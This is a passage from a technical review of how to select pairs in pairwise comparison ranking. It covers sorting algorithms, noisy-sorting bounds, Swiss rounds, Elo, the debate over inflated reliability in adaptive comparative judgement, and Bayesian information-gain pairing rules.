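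The third was a set of 6,120 animated images, which visitors to a website had compared by how well they expressed happiness. The real answers were too sparse to replay, so the researchers fitted a model to them and used it to simulate more. After a million comparisons, random pairing had 14% more displacement than Quicksort and 23% more than Mergesort. Mergesort needed about half as many comparisons as random pairing to reach any level of accuracy.

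The pool was too large for the Bayesian rules, as the time each rule took to choose a single pair shows:

| Pairing rule | 100 options | 1,000 options | 10,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksort or Mergesort | under 0.00001 s | under 0.00001 s | under 0.00001 s |
| Uncertainty sampling | 0.05 s | 0.5 s | 11 s |
| Bayesian, two versions | 0.3 to 0.9 s | 40 to 71 s | stopped after 10 hours |

These timings are from 2017, and faster approximations have since narrowed the gap. *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020) proposed one and tested it against repeated Quicksort on 20 simulated options. The information-based rules gave more accurate scores than Quicksort whether the options were close together or far apart, but had no clear advantage in getting the order right. So sorting looks better suited to projects that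 need a ranking than to those that need the distances between options.

Simpler rules may also work better when answers are very noisy. In simulations from *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (Webb and Picinali, 2025), Swiss rounds and another rule that pairs options with similar scores could beat a Bayesian rule when 30% of the answers were flipped at random. Webb and Picinali suggest that noise makes predictions of which pair will be most informative less reliable.

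Few studies have tried sorting with live raters. In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*, Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022) had two technicians rank 50 brain scans by how badly patient movement had blurred them. Sorting took one technician 206 comparisons and the other 211, instead of the 1,225 needed to compare every pair. Agreement between them was slightly higher with sorting, at 0.77 compared with 0.71, though a study with only two raters can't show much about reliability. The more experienced technician took 2.6 times as long over each pair but still finished in 11 minutes instead of 25. Jang and colleagues think the shorter task may have encouraged more care. The pairs were also harder, which would slow raters down, so a budget based on the time per random pair will be too low for a sort.

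A sort also makes some raters wait, because each step depends on earlier answers. Quicksort causes less waiting than binary insertion, since all the comparisons with one pivot can happen at once. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (2025) used this with a language model as the rater. In one test, Quicksort made 249 comparisons per query. Sending them in batches of up to 128 instead of two cut calls to the model from about 129 to 14, with no loss of ranking quality.

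### What it costs to get the order exactly right

One way to recover an order without mistakes from noisy comparisons is to repeat each comparison and take the majority answer. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022) shows that a fixed number of repeats isn't enough for large pools, because with so many comparisons, some majority will eventually be wrong. The number of repeats has to grow with log n, where n is the number of items, which brings the total to the order of n(log n)² comparisons.

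Better algorithms put the repeats where they are needed. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found the exact minimum for large pools when each answer is independently wrong with probability p:

comparisons ≈ [1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) · log₂((1 − p)/p))] · n log₂ n

where I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the number of bits one noisy answer conveys. The first term is the cost of finding the order, and the second is roughly the cost of checking every pair of neighbours. The bracket is 1 when raters never err, 2.3 at a 10% error rate, 6.6 at 25% and 43 at 40%. For 100 options, n log₂ n is about 660, so a 10% error rate means roughly 1,500 comparisons.

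Even that is optimistic for essays, because the error rate between neighbours is close to 50%. If 100 essays are evenly spread over 7 logits, neighbours are about 0.07 logits apart, and the better one wins less than 52% of the time. By Lee's formula, separating one such pair would take about 8,600 direct votes. A project with a realistic budget has to accept some misplaced neighbours.

Repeats are also useless if the rater gives the same answer again. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2018) studied this case in *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors*, assuming that each pair has a small fixed chance of a permanently wrong answer. Perfect sorting is impossible under this assumption. No algorithm can guarantee better than a total displacement proportional to n and a maximum displacement for any one option proportional to log n. Their algorithm achieves both in time proportional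 to n log n. Repeated sorts should use different raters where possible, since the same person may repeat the same mistakes.

### Using the inferred pairs as data

Maystre and Grossglauser discard everything the sort inferred, but Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) use it in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They train reward models for simulated robots from comparisons between short clips of movement. They order the clips by binary insertion and train on every pair in the resulting list, whether or not anyone compared it. Each answer yields about 11 training pairs.

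The drawback of sorting is less variety, since 500 answers cover only about 240 clips, compared with up to 1,000 for independent pairs. Sorting still did much better on most tasks. On a task where the robot has to close a box, it raised the success rate from 11% to 52% with the same kind of reward model. It was also more robust when the researchers flipped some of the answers at random.

However, the answers came mostly from a program that knew the true rewards, so apart from those deliberate flips, there were few errors to spread through transitivity. The inferred pairs also aren't independent evidence, even if they improve the reward model, so an analyst who fed 11 pairs per answer into an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would get standard errors that were far too small.

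## Pairing options with similar records: Swiss rounds, Elo and adaptive comparative judgement

A sorting algorithm finds close pairs without keeping scores. Chess organisers get much the same effect with a simple score, by pairing players who have the same number of wins so far. In the 2000s, researchers in England used this idea in a system for assessing coursework and reported higher reliability than conventional marking usually achieves. Assessment researchers have argued since 2015 about how much of that reliability was real.

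### Swiss rounds on eight essays

In a Swiss tournament, a format used in chess, first-round pairings are random. After that, each player meets someone with the same number of wins, or as close to it as possible, and nobody meets the same opponent twice. Suppose the options are eight essays, labelled A to H from best to worst, and the rater always picks the better essay in each pair.

| Round | Pairs (winner first) | Wins after the round |
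|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–E, B–C, D–H, F–G | A, B, D, F: 1. C, E, G, H: 0 |
| 2 | A–F, B–D, C–G, E–H | A, B: 2. C, D, E, F: 1. G, H: 0 |
| 3 | A–B, C–D, E–F, G–H | A: 3. B, C, E: 2. D, F, G: 1. H: 0 |
| 4 | A–C, B–E, D–G, F–H | A: 4. B: 3. C, D, E, F: 2. G: 1. H: 0 |

Each essay appears four times, making 16 of the 28 possible comparisons. By the third round, all four pairs are neighbours in the true order. The fourth round has to include pairs that are further apart, because some of the closest pairs have already been compared.

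Unlike Quicksort, this compares every essay the same number of times, and a wrong answer affects the ranking less. If the rater had mistakenly preferred E to A in the first round, A would have joined the essays with no wins, been compared with weaker essays and started climbing again. Raters can also split each round between them and work at the same time, waiting only between rounds.

The win totals make a poor final score, though. C, D, E and F all finish on two wins, but C lost only to A and B, while F's wins came against G and H. A Bradley-Terry model accounts for opponents' strength, so it can separate essays with equal totals. The Swiss system determines only which essays are compared, so the analyst still has to choose how to score the results.

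### Elo scores the results but doesn't choose the pairs

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players, does the other half of the job. It starts from each player's current rating R and works out an expected result:

expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the game, A's rating changes by K × (actual result − expected result), where a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and K is a step size the organiser picks. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

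Suppose A has a rating of 1,500, B has 1,700 and K is 32. A's expected result is 0.24. If A wins, A gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and the new ratings are 1,524 and 1,676. If B wins, as expected, B gains only about 8 points and A loses the same number.

Elo's formula for the expected result is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. A difference of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds by ten, or adds 2.3 logits, so odds of two to one correspond to about 120 points. The actual result minus the expected one is the surprise, y − p, from the derivation of information. Each update therefore moves the two ratings in the direction that makes the latest result more likely. Because the updates happen one at a time, the final ratings depend on the order of the games, and recent games count for more. This suits chess players, whose strength changes, but is a drawback when rating essays, which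 stay the same.

The Elo formula does not choose opponents. A chess player's rating can come from games in Swiss tournaments, league matches or private invitations. Elo becomes part of a pairing rule only when current ratings are also used to find opponents, as on online chess sites. So researchers who report only that they used Elo have not explained how they chose their pairs.

Routh, Paramasivam and colleagues (2023) used Elo only for scoring in *Rating and ranking preparedness characteristics important for veterinary workplace clinical training*. They wanted to know which of 91 skills, attitudes and kinds of knowledge matter most when veterinary students start working with patients. In earlier research using seven-point scales, students had rated every theme as important or very important, which gave little guidance on what to teach first. This time, 901 students and supervisors each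 answered 50 pairs drawn at random from all 4,095 possible pairs, giving 45,050 comparisons, or about 990 for each characteristic.

Routh and colleagues gave every characteristic a starting rating of zero and treated each answer as a chess game. To remove the effect of order, they ran the answers through the algorithm in 500 random sequences and averaged the ratings. When they split one group of respondents into two halves of 67 people and scored each half separately, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.92. A single Bradley-Terry fit, which doesn't depend on the order of the answers, would probably have given a very similar scale. Routh and colleagues list random pairing among the conditions for a stable Elo ranking, and adaptive systems don't meet that condition.

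### The e-scape trial

Adaptive comparative judgement (ACJ) came out of e-scape, a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, on new ways to assess design and technology coursework. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early trial in which six judges shared 20 paper portfolios around a table. Judges were soon waiting for portfolios that others were using, and the rest were jumbled together. Putting the portfolios on a website solved this problem and let software choose each pair based on the judgements so far, using a method that the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt designed.

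The main trial, reported in 2009, had 357 portfolios, each recording seven hours of a student's design work in drawings, photographs, video and sound. The 28 judges were mostly teachers from the participating schools. They made 3,416 judgements, which covered less than 6% of the possible pairs and gave each portfolio about 19 comparisons.

The first four rounds were Swiss rounds, which divided the portfolios into five bands, from no wins to four. The software then paired portfolios by estimated score. After every round it refitted a Rasch model, which for paired comparisons is the same as the Bradley-Terry model, and looked for pairs about 0.67 logits apart. These pairs have odds of about two to one, so they are easier to judge than even ones, and they still provide 90% of the maximum information. Further rules balanced the number of comparisons per portfolio and stopped a judge from seeing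 the same pair twice. Judging ended after 17 rounds.

Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.95, which is very high for a school examination. The figure is the scale separation reliability (SSR), which depends only on how large the spread of the scores is compared with their typical error:

SSR = 1 − (error / spread)²

The portfolios' scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 logits and an average error of about 0.67 logits (coincidentally the same as the gap between paired portfolios). Pollitt gave the ratio of the two as 4.45, so the SSR is 1 − 1/4.45² = 0.95.

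The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the spread is real. If the portfolios' true standard deviation were half as large, at 1.5 logits, the same error would give an SSR of 0.80. The formula gives the same result whether the portfolios vary widely or the pairing rule has stretched the scale.

Other ACJ projects reported similar figures. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays.

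### High reliability from random answers

Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, simulated the method in 2015 with some judges answering at random. Their answers contained no information about quality, so the correct reliability was zero. Adaptive pairing could still produce an SSR above 0.8, according to *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015).

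Suppose every option has 20 comparisons and each answer is a coin toss. The standard error of a score is then about 0.45 logits. With random pairs, luck alone spreads the scores by about the same amount, so the two cancel in the formula and SSR is near zero. The pairing rule only has to increase the spread to 1 logit for SSR to reach 0.8.

Pairing essays by their records can make equally good essays seem to differ in quality. In an extreme example, 100 equally good essays are paired and a coin toss decides every comparison, so 50 essays win in the first round. After that, the first-round winners are compared only with each other, and so are the losers. However many rounds follow, the only comparisons between the two groups are the 50 from the first round, all won by the same group. The best-fitting gap between the groups is therefore infinite, although the true gap is zero.

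With random pairing, the effect of early luck would mostly disappear. In each of the next 19 rounds, about 25 pairs would match a first-round winner with a first-round loser, and each side would win about half. Over all 20 rounds, the first-round winners would win about 55% of their comparisons with the first-round losers, which implies a gap of about 0.2 logits.

Real Swiss rounds are less extreme, because an essay that wins and then loses can meet one that lost and then won. The stretching happens more gradually:

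1. Some essays get lucky early on and receive scores that are too high.
2. The pairing rule matches them with other high scorers, many of which were also lucky.
3. The model adds an essay's own record to the strength of its opponents. Winning three comparisons out of four against average essays is worth ln 3, or 1.1 logits. The same record against essays that already stand at 1.1 logits is worth 2.2, so one essay's luck is added to another's.
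4. When the lucky essays go on to beat each other about half the time, this is exactly what the model expects of equally strong essays. Those results bring none of them down.
5. At the bottom of the scale, the same process pushes unlucky essays further down.

Meanwhile the pairs look close, so each answer counts as highly informative in the model and the estimated errors are small. The SSR rises because the spread has grown and the errors have shrunk. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, accept that part of the reduction in error may be genuine. The growth in spread is artificial, because it comes from making contradictory answers less likely to turn up.

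It is tempting to conclude that the Bradley-Terry model is the wrong one to fit to adaptive data. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, show that this isn't quite right. The probability of everything that happened in an assessment is a product of two parts:

[chance of each answer, given the pair and the scores] × [chance of each pair, given the earlier answers]

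Only the first part depends on the true scores. The second part depends on the software and on answers already recorded, so it doesn't affect which scores fit best. The same answers to the same pairs therefore give the same scores, whether the pairs were chosen adaptively or at random. But adaptive selection produces answers whose best-fitting scores are extreme more often than random selection does. An analyst with only one set of answers can't detect this by refitting the model.

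Hamilton and Tawn showed this effect by simulating 100 options over 20 rounds, 1,000 times for each set of conditions. With random pairs, all four estimation methods they tried gave nearly unbiased scores. With Swiss rounds, all four overestimated strong options and underestimated weak ones, though one did so much less. The bias should shrink as comparisons accumulate, but 20 rounds were not enough to remove it.

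Adaptive pairing distorts the order of the scores less than the distances between them. Verhavert and colleagues point out that someone who only wants a ranking may not have much of a problem, apart from being too confident in it. An examiner who uses the scores as marks has a bigger problem, because students at both ends of the scale end up too far from the middle.

### A test on real essays

Simulations depend on their assumptions, so Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, tested the method with examiners. They used 150 English essays from the GCSE, the exam students in England take at 16. Eighteen examiners compared the essays in adaptively chosen pairs, with about 14 comparisons per essay, and sixteen others compared them in random pairs, with about 13 per essay.

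To measure the stretching, the examiners from the adaptive study also judged almost every pair within a subset of 20 essays. When raters judge all the pairs, no pairing rule can favour some pairs over others. Comparing the essays' spread on the adaptive scale with their spread on the all-pairs scale therefore shows how far the adaptive scale stretched them.

| | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
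| SSR as reported | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SSR after correcting for the stretching | 0.84 | not needed |
| Standard deviation of the scores, in logits | 4.65 | 1.77 |

(These are the final figures. The conference version in 2017 had 0.82 and 0.70 in place of 0.84 and 0.72.)

No pairing rule could have achieved the reported reliability of 0.97. A comparison gives at most 0.25 units of information, so an essay with 14.4 comparisons can't have a squared error below 1/(14.4 × 0.25), or 0.28. When Hamilton and Tawn combined all the answers from the study, the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 logits, and so a variance of about 2.3. Even if every pair had been perfectly matched, the reliability could not have been higher than 2.3/(2.3 + 0.28), or 0.89. The adaptive answers alone also gave a higher SSR than all the answers together, which was another warning sign because adding data should not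 make a scale less reliable.

After the correction, the adaptive scale is still more reliable, at 0.84 against 0.72 for random pairing. Random pairing would have needed roughly twice as many comparisons to reach the same reliability, according to the standard formula for how reliability grows with the amount of data. This is about the largest saving one would expect from better matching in a pool like this. However, the two studies used different examiners, which may explain some of the difference.

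The adaptive scale's higher reliability didn't bring its scores any closer to an outside standard. Vitello and Bramley compared both scales with the Principal Examiner's marks for the same essay and for a different essay. The scale from random pairs correlated slightly better with those marks. The difference was too small to show that random pairing is more valid, but it doesn't support the adaptive scale's higher reliability figure.

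Digital Assess, the company that ran the e-scape software, had meanwhile found the same problem while working with the International Baccalaureate, which runs a school-leaving diploma. Two separate panels used ACJ to rank the same essays on the theory of knowledge. According to Kimbell, SSR was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. If both scales had been 95% free of error and the panels had valued the same things, the correlation should have been close to 0.95.

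Stretching may not explain the whole shortfall, since two panels can also disagree about what makes a good philosophical essay. In two studies of mathematics work using the same software, SSR was about 0.9 and separate panels agreed at 0.86 and 0.87. Raters probably agree more readily about mathematics, and clear answers leave fewer chance results for the pairing rule to build on.

### The defence and the remedies

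Pollitt replied that the 2015 simulations didn't resemble real assessments, because real essays differ a great deal in quality. His own simulations used a spread of quality taken from earlier ACJ studies. His objection to the coin-toss case is fair, because no sensible panel judges at random, and stretching matters less when the options are far apart. But his critics pointed out that the argument was circular, because they suspected the spreads in those earlier studies were themselves inflated. The GCSE study was meant to settle the matter with real data. Its adaptive scale was more than twice as wide as the scale from random pairs of the same essays, which is hard to reconcile with Pollitt's position.

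**Wider gaps.** The software team accepted the criticism. In 2018 two of its researchers, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, published simulations of 100 options over 40 rounds. Kimbell reports that SSR was too high during the first ten rounds under every setting they tried, especially when raters found the options hard to tell apart. Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended keeping paired options 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart instead of 0.67, and not trusting SSR before the fifteenth round with the smaller gap or the twelfth with the larger one. RM Education later bought the software and built the changes into its product, RM Compare.

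Kimbell asked Bramley about this in 2020. Bramley thought that a gap of 1.5 logits was sensible and that 1.9 logits was a realistic standard deviation for the options. With those values, he expected 15 rounds to remove the inflation, but he asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth having.

The modified method saves little in a pool like that. A pair 1.5 logits apart carries 0.149 units of information, while random pairs from a pool with a standard deviation of 1.9 logits carry about 0.125 on average, so 15 rounds of the modified method give about as much information as 18 random rounds. A pair 2.5 logits apart carries only 0.070, less than the random average. The method does save a lot in much more varied pools. Rangel-Smith and Lynch also simulated a standard deviation of 6.6 logits, where random pairs average only about 0.04. But in such a pool, an essay one standard deviation above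 the average would beat an average one about 700 times for every loss, and few sets of essays are that easy to judge.

**Reference sets.** Another remedy is to compare new options only with old ones whose scores are already fixed. Verhavert and colleagues took the idea from computerised adaptive testing, which picks exam questions to suit each student. Testing avoids the stretching problem because the difficulty of each question is set in an earlier trial with hundreds of students. In Verhavert's method, judges first compare a new essay with an average one from the reference set. After each judgement, the software updates the new essay's score and picks the reference essay with the closest score for the next comparison. An essay that wins by luck is then compared with stronger ones, but their scores don't change with the new results, so luck in one new essay's score can't add to luck in another's.

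They tried this on 160 economics essays that examiners had already scaled using about 30 mostly random comparisons each. They took out 20 essays, kept the other 140 as the reference set, and had ten of the same examiners place the 20 again with ten comparisons each. The spread of the 20 was 2.23 logits, close to the original 2.15. The spread rose to 2.88 with a reference set built from fewer answers, whose SSR was 0.80, and to 3.40 with one whose SSR was 0.50.

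Verhavert and colleagues recommend a reference set with an SSR of at least 0.80, because the average error in the scores hardly fell above that level. In their results, however, a set at 0.80 still stretched the new scores by about a third, so anyone who needs the distances between scores as well as their order needs a higher SSR. The method makes most sense for exams that recur every year, because one large calibration can serve many cohorts. For a single set of essays, the calibration would take more comparisons than it saved.

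Hamilton and Tawn keep the adaptive pairing but change how scores are estimated. Most software applies a small penalty to keep scores finite, and the usual penalty depends on the share of comparisons an option has won. Under adaptive pairing, almost every option wins about half its comparisons because its opponents are about as strong as it is. An essay at +3 logits that has won 10 of its 20 comparisons therefore gets no correction.

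Their preferred penalty behaves as if each option had also beaten every other option in the pool a tiny fraction of a time, and lost to it equally often. These imaginary results add up to only 0.3 wins and 0.3 losses per option. But they include comparisons between the top and the bottom of the scale, which adaptive pairing avoids, and they pull a stretched scale back together. Hamilton and Tawn refitted the GCSE data with several methods and compared the standard deviations:

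| Estimation method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | no finite fit | 1.52 |
| Common penalty, based on share of wins | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Whole-pool penalty, 0.3 wins and losses | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Whole-pool penalty, 0.5 wins and losses | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The choice of penalty changes the adaptive scale by a factor of three but barely changes the combined scale. The stronger penalty brings the adaptive scale close to the combined one, but it seems to shrink the random scale too much, and nobody can know the right strength in advance. The adaptive and combined scales are also not fully independent, because the combined data include the adaptive answers.

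Hamilton and Tawn therefore suggest estimating the stretching with a bootstrap. The analyst treats the fitted scores as true, simulates the whole assessment many times with the same pairing rule, and refits the scores each time. If an option with a fitted score of 2.0 logits averages 2.6 across the simulations, the estimated stretching is 0.6 and the corrected score is 1.4. In their tests, 40 simulations per assessment removed nearly all the bias. But the bootstrap needs the exact pairing rule, so they couldn't apply it to the GCSE data, where the details of the algorithm weren't available.

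### Evidence on the modified software

The best recent test of RM Compare is by Wang and Zheng (2025), in *Assessing intelligibility as conceptualised within the CEFR-companion volume (CV) framework*. They recorded 30 Mandarin speakers repeating four English sentences and had two panels of six judges, one experienced and one novice, rank how easy the speakers were to understand. Each panel compared each recording about 20 times on average. The average SSR was 0.94 for the experienced judges and 0.91 for the novices. The correlations between the two panels' rankings were between 0.87 and 0.93, and both panels' rankings agreed well with conventional marks.

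That is much better than the International Baccalaureate result, and it suggests that any remaining inflation was small here. But 30 recordings make only 435 pairs, and each panel made about 300 comparisons per sentence, so the software had much less choice of pairs than it would with 300 essays. Wang and Zheng also point out that they can't tell whether their SSR figures are inflated, because they didn't compare adaptive with non-adaptive pairing.

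One of their novice judges worried that a speaker who did badly early on might never meet the better ones. Giving every option the same number of comparisons doesn't remove this concern, because adaptive pairing still gives them different opponents. Wang and Zheng answer that the model accounts for opponents' strength. This is true on average, but the stretching shows that the model doesn't fully make up for early bad luck.

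RM Compare's advice to its users goes further than the evidence. *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* suggests planning for around ten comparisons per option in high-stakes sessions, watching SSR, and adding rounds only if it has not reached 0.8. It bases this on the meta-analysis by Kinnear and colleagues, but they derived their rule from non-adaptive data, and it works out at about 20 comparisons per option. Ten is also below the 12 to 15 rounds that Rangel-Smith and Lynch wanted before anyone trusted SSR. A user who stops as soon as SSR reaches 0.8 may stop when it is most inflated.

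Many researchers have avoided the problem by giving up adaptive pairing. Hamilton and Tawn note that No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped looking into its own adaptive scheme for this reason. They think this is a pity, since adaptive pairing gets more information from each answer.

### Checking an adaptive scale

A project that uses adaptive pairing needs evidence of reliability other than SSR. The most convincing check is to have two separate panels rank the same options and correlate the results, as the International Baccalaureate and Wang and Zheng did. Each panel needs its own run of the software. Splitting one panel in half afterwards doesn't work as well, because the software used answers from both halves to choose the pairs, which can inflate the agreement between them. Two full panels require twice as much judging, but the project can pool their answers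 for the final scores.

Comparing every pair within a subset of the options takes fewer judgements. Twenty options make 190 pairs, whatever the size of the pool. The subset should cover the whole range of quality, and the people who judged the main set should judge it too. Suppose the full adaptive scale has a standard deviation of 3 logits and a typical error of 0.6, so that SSR is 0.96. If the 20 options are twice as spread out on the adaptive scale as on the all-pairs scale, a fairer estimate of the overall standard deviation is 1.5. With the same error, SSR falls to 0.84.

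Anyone with the pairing software can also repeat Bramley's coin-toss test before recruiting raters, by feeding the software random answers for the planned number of rounds and noting the SSR. If random answers give an SSR of 0.6, then 0.8 from real raters is much weaker evidence than it looks.

A reader can check from the published report alone whether an SSR figure is possible. If the true scores have variance V and each option has m comparisons, SSR can't exceed V/(V + 4/m). For e-scape, with about 19 comparisons per portfolio and Bramley's realistic standard deviation of 1.9 logits, the limit is just under 0.95. With that standard deviation, Pollitt's figure would have required almost perfectly matched pairs from the first round, when the software was still choosing them at random.

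## Calculating the most informative next pair, and when to stop

Swiss rounds and adaptive comparative judgement pair options whose estimated scores are close. They take little account of how certain those estimates are, so they can keep pairing two options after raters have already measured the gap between them precisely. A fuller calculation uses a probability distribution over the scores instead of one estimate per option. Before each question, the program calculates how every possible answer would change that distribution, then selects the pair with the largest expected gain in information.

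*Adaptive Paired Comparison Design* (Glickman and Jensen, 2005) applied this idea to tournaments. Organisers often know something about the players before the first round, but the pairing systems that used this knowledge were mostly improvised. Glickman and Jensen instead used Bayesian experimental design, starting with a prior distribution for the players' strengths and choosing the pairings expected to add the most information about them. They found the best pairings with an optimisation method from graph theory, and used simulated data to compare their method with random pairing and a system used in chess tournaments.

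### Why the closest pair can waste a vote

Suppose a program has to choose which of two pairs of essays to have compared next. Raters have already compared A with B about 100 times, and the estimated gap is 0 logits with a variance of 0.04. They have hardly compared C with D, and the estimated gap is 1 logit in C's favour with a variance of 1.

If the current variance of a gap is v, one more answer reduces it to about

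1 / (1/v + p(1−p))

where p(1−p) is the information in the answer. For A and B, this is 1/(25 + 0.25), or 0.0396. For C and D, it is 1/(1 + 0.197), or 0.84.

| | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gap, in logits | 0 | 1 |
| Variance now | 0.0400 | 1.00 |
| Variance after one more answer | 0.0396 | 0.84 |
| Entropy of the predicted answer | 1 bit | 0.88 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.007 bits | 0.12 bits |

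Another vote on A and B would move their estimated gap by only 0.02 logits. A win for C would raise the estimated gap between C and D from 1 to about 1.26 logits, and a win for D would cut it to about 0.4. The program should therefore ask about C and D, even though A and B are the closer pair.

The last row of the table is the quantity that most of these methods maximise. Mikhailiuk and colleagues define it as

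expected information gain = P(i wins) · D(beliefs if i wins ‖ beliefs now) + P(j wins) · D(beliefs if j wins ‖ beliefs now)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is large when an answer would greatly shift or narrow the beliefs.

The same quantity also equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true scores were known. A vote between A and B is equally likely to go either way, so its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. But someone who knew both scores would still face 0.993 bits of uncertainty, so the answer reveals almost nothing about the scores, only about 0.007 bits.

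When the beliefs are roughly normal, the gain is about ½ log(1 + p(1−p) · v). It is therefore large when the match is reasonably even, which raises p(1−p), and the gap is poorly measured, which raises v. In the electrical picture, v is the effective resistance between the two options, which is high when the connections between them are weak. *D-optimal adaptive comparative judgment* proposes marking exams with *D-optimal* designs, which maximise the determinant of the information matrix. One more comparison multiplies that determinant by 1 + p(1−p) · v, so both criteria lead to the same choice for a single question.

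### Entropy and the knowledge gradient

The pairwise entropy rule is simpler because it leaves out the subtraction. It picks the pair whose result is hardest to predict, here A and B. *A Bayesian active learning approach to comparative judgement within education assessment* (Gray, Rahat and colleagues, 2024) develops an entropy rule for marking students' work. Its model estimates each pair's result separately, so an untried pair looks uncertain even when other comparisons make its result fairly obvious.

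A knowledge-gradient rule starts from the purpose of the ranking. The designer picks a measure U of how good the current result is, and the program calculates

P(i wins) · U(after i wins) + P(j wins) · U(after j wins) − U(now)

for every pair. It then asks about the pair with the largest value. A committee funding three proposals could let U be the probability that its current top three are the right ones. Questions about proposals far down the list would then score close to zero.

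For ranking a whole set of essays, Jayasinghe and colleagues built three versions. KG-Tau picks the pair whose comparison is expected to change the current order most. KG-Entropy picks the pair expected to most reduce uncertainty about each essay's rank, and KG-SSR picks the pair expected to most increase scale separation reliability.

### A test of six strategies

In October 2026, Jayasinghe and colleagues tested these three rules against pairwise entropy and random pairing, with and without repeats. They used a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the scores come from a normal distribution and estimates its spread from the answers. Information from the whole pool helps stabilize the scores of options with few comparisons. The model recovered rankings more accurately than the earlier model of Gray and colleagues at every noise level.

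The simulations covered pools of 5 to 25 options and budgets of 5 to 30 times the number of options, with 50 runs of each combination. The options' true quality had a spread of 15 points. Their apparent quality also fluctuated from one comparison to the next, by anywhere from almost nothing to 10 points.

Pairwise entropy gave the best rankings in every setting with fluctuations of up to 5 points, with KG-SSR close behind. At 10 points, KG-SSR did better. The differences were small. With ten options, 100 comparisons and 10-point fluctuations, the typical run put four of the 45 pairs in the wrong order under pairwise entropy and three under KG-SSR.

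Jayasinghe and colleagues regard fluctuations of 5 points as closer to a real assessment. These give the options a standard deviation of roughly 3.6 logits on the Bradley-Terry scale, slightly above the usual range in comparative judgement studies. Fluctuations of 10 points give about 1.8 logits, close to the 1.9 that Bramley considered realistic. The 10-point condition, the noisiest, may therefore be the best guide to real essays, and the entropy rule lost its lead there.

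The budgets were also large. Only four of the 20 combinations of pool size and budget had fewer comparisons than pairs, so the experiment shows more about which pairs should get repeat votes than about which pairs to leave out when the pool is large.

KG-Entropy was the weakest strategy, and it seems to have spread its comparisons too widely. With 15 options and 450 comparisons, it covered 99% of the 105 pairs, while the successful entropy rule covered only 49%. Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that KG-Entropy explored too little, but their coverage figures are evidence against this.

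Leaving half the pairs out matters for the theory. Jayasinghe and colleagues proved that their model eventually finds the true order under adaptive pairing, but the proof requires every pair to keep receiving some share of the comparisons. The entropy rule and KG-SSR don't guarantee that. Choosing a random pair 20% of the time restores the guarantee, and in the simulations it barely affected accuracy. This precaution also supplies answers from pairs that would otherwise never be compared.

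### Replacing 30% of the answers with coin tosses

In another test, coin tosses replaced some of the answers. With ten options, 100 comparisons and 5-point fluctuations, the entropy rule typically got two of the 45 pairs wrong, even when 30% of the answers were random. At the highest noise level, the entropy rule could tolerate 20% random answers while keeping the share of wrongly ordered pairs to 10%, but KG-SSR could tolerate none.

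A random answer contains no information about the options, so a project that needs only 70 genuine answers can stop at 70. It doesn't need to mix in random answers, which Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest could reduce the amount of human judgement required. Their result is more useful as reassurance that a few careless raters won't ruin a ranking.

It is less reassuring about the distances between scores. If 30% of answers are random, an option that should win 90% of the time wins only 78%. The apparent gap shrinks from 2.2 logits to about 1.3, even though the order stays the same.

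### Making the calculation fast enough

A program that plans one answer ahead calculates a hypothetical update for each of the two possible results of every pair. That means 90 updates before each question for 10 options, and 380 for 20. Jayasinghe and colleagues replaced a slow simulation for each update with a formula that approximates the new scores and their uncertainty.

Mikhailiuk and colleagues save time by usually skipping the information-gain calculation for pairs with a predictable winner, which removes up to 80% of the calculations. They also choose pairs in batches. The program gives each pair a weight of one divided by its expected information gain, then finds the set of pairs that connects all the options with the lowest total weight. This set, called a minimum spanning tree, contains n − 1 pairs for n options, and several raters can work through them at once.

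Each batch also includes every option at least once, so none is neglected. Choosing the best pair at each step doesn't necessarily produce the best set of pairs. When Mikhailiuk and colleagues let the program choose one pair at a time, it compared some options far more often than others, and its scores grew worse relative to the batch version's as answers accumulated.

In a simulation with 200 options, the new method needed 7,065 comparisons to reach a set level of accuracy. The best earlier batch method, which updated its estimates for only the two options in each comparison, needed 10,550. At five seconds a comparison, that is 9.8 hours instead of 14.6. But when the options were close together, the new method compared every pair roughly equally often, as a fixed schedule would.

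Software can also divide the work between two models. The documentation for one R package, *within set adaptive design*, describes a fast rating system that updates after every answer and chooses the pairs, and a slower Bayesian model that periodically processes all the answers.

### The slow start

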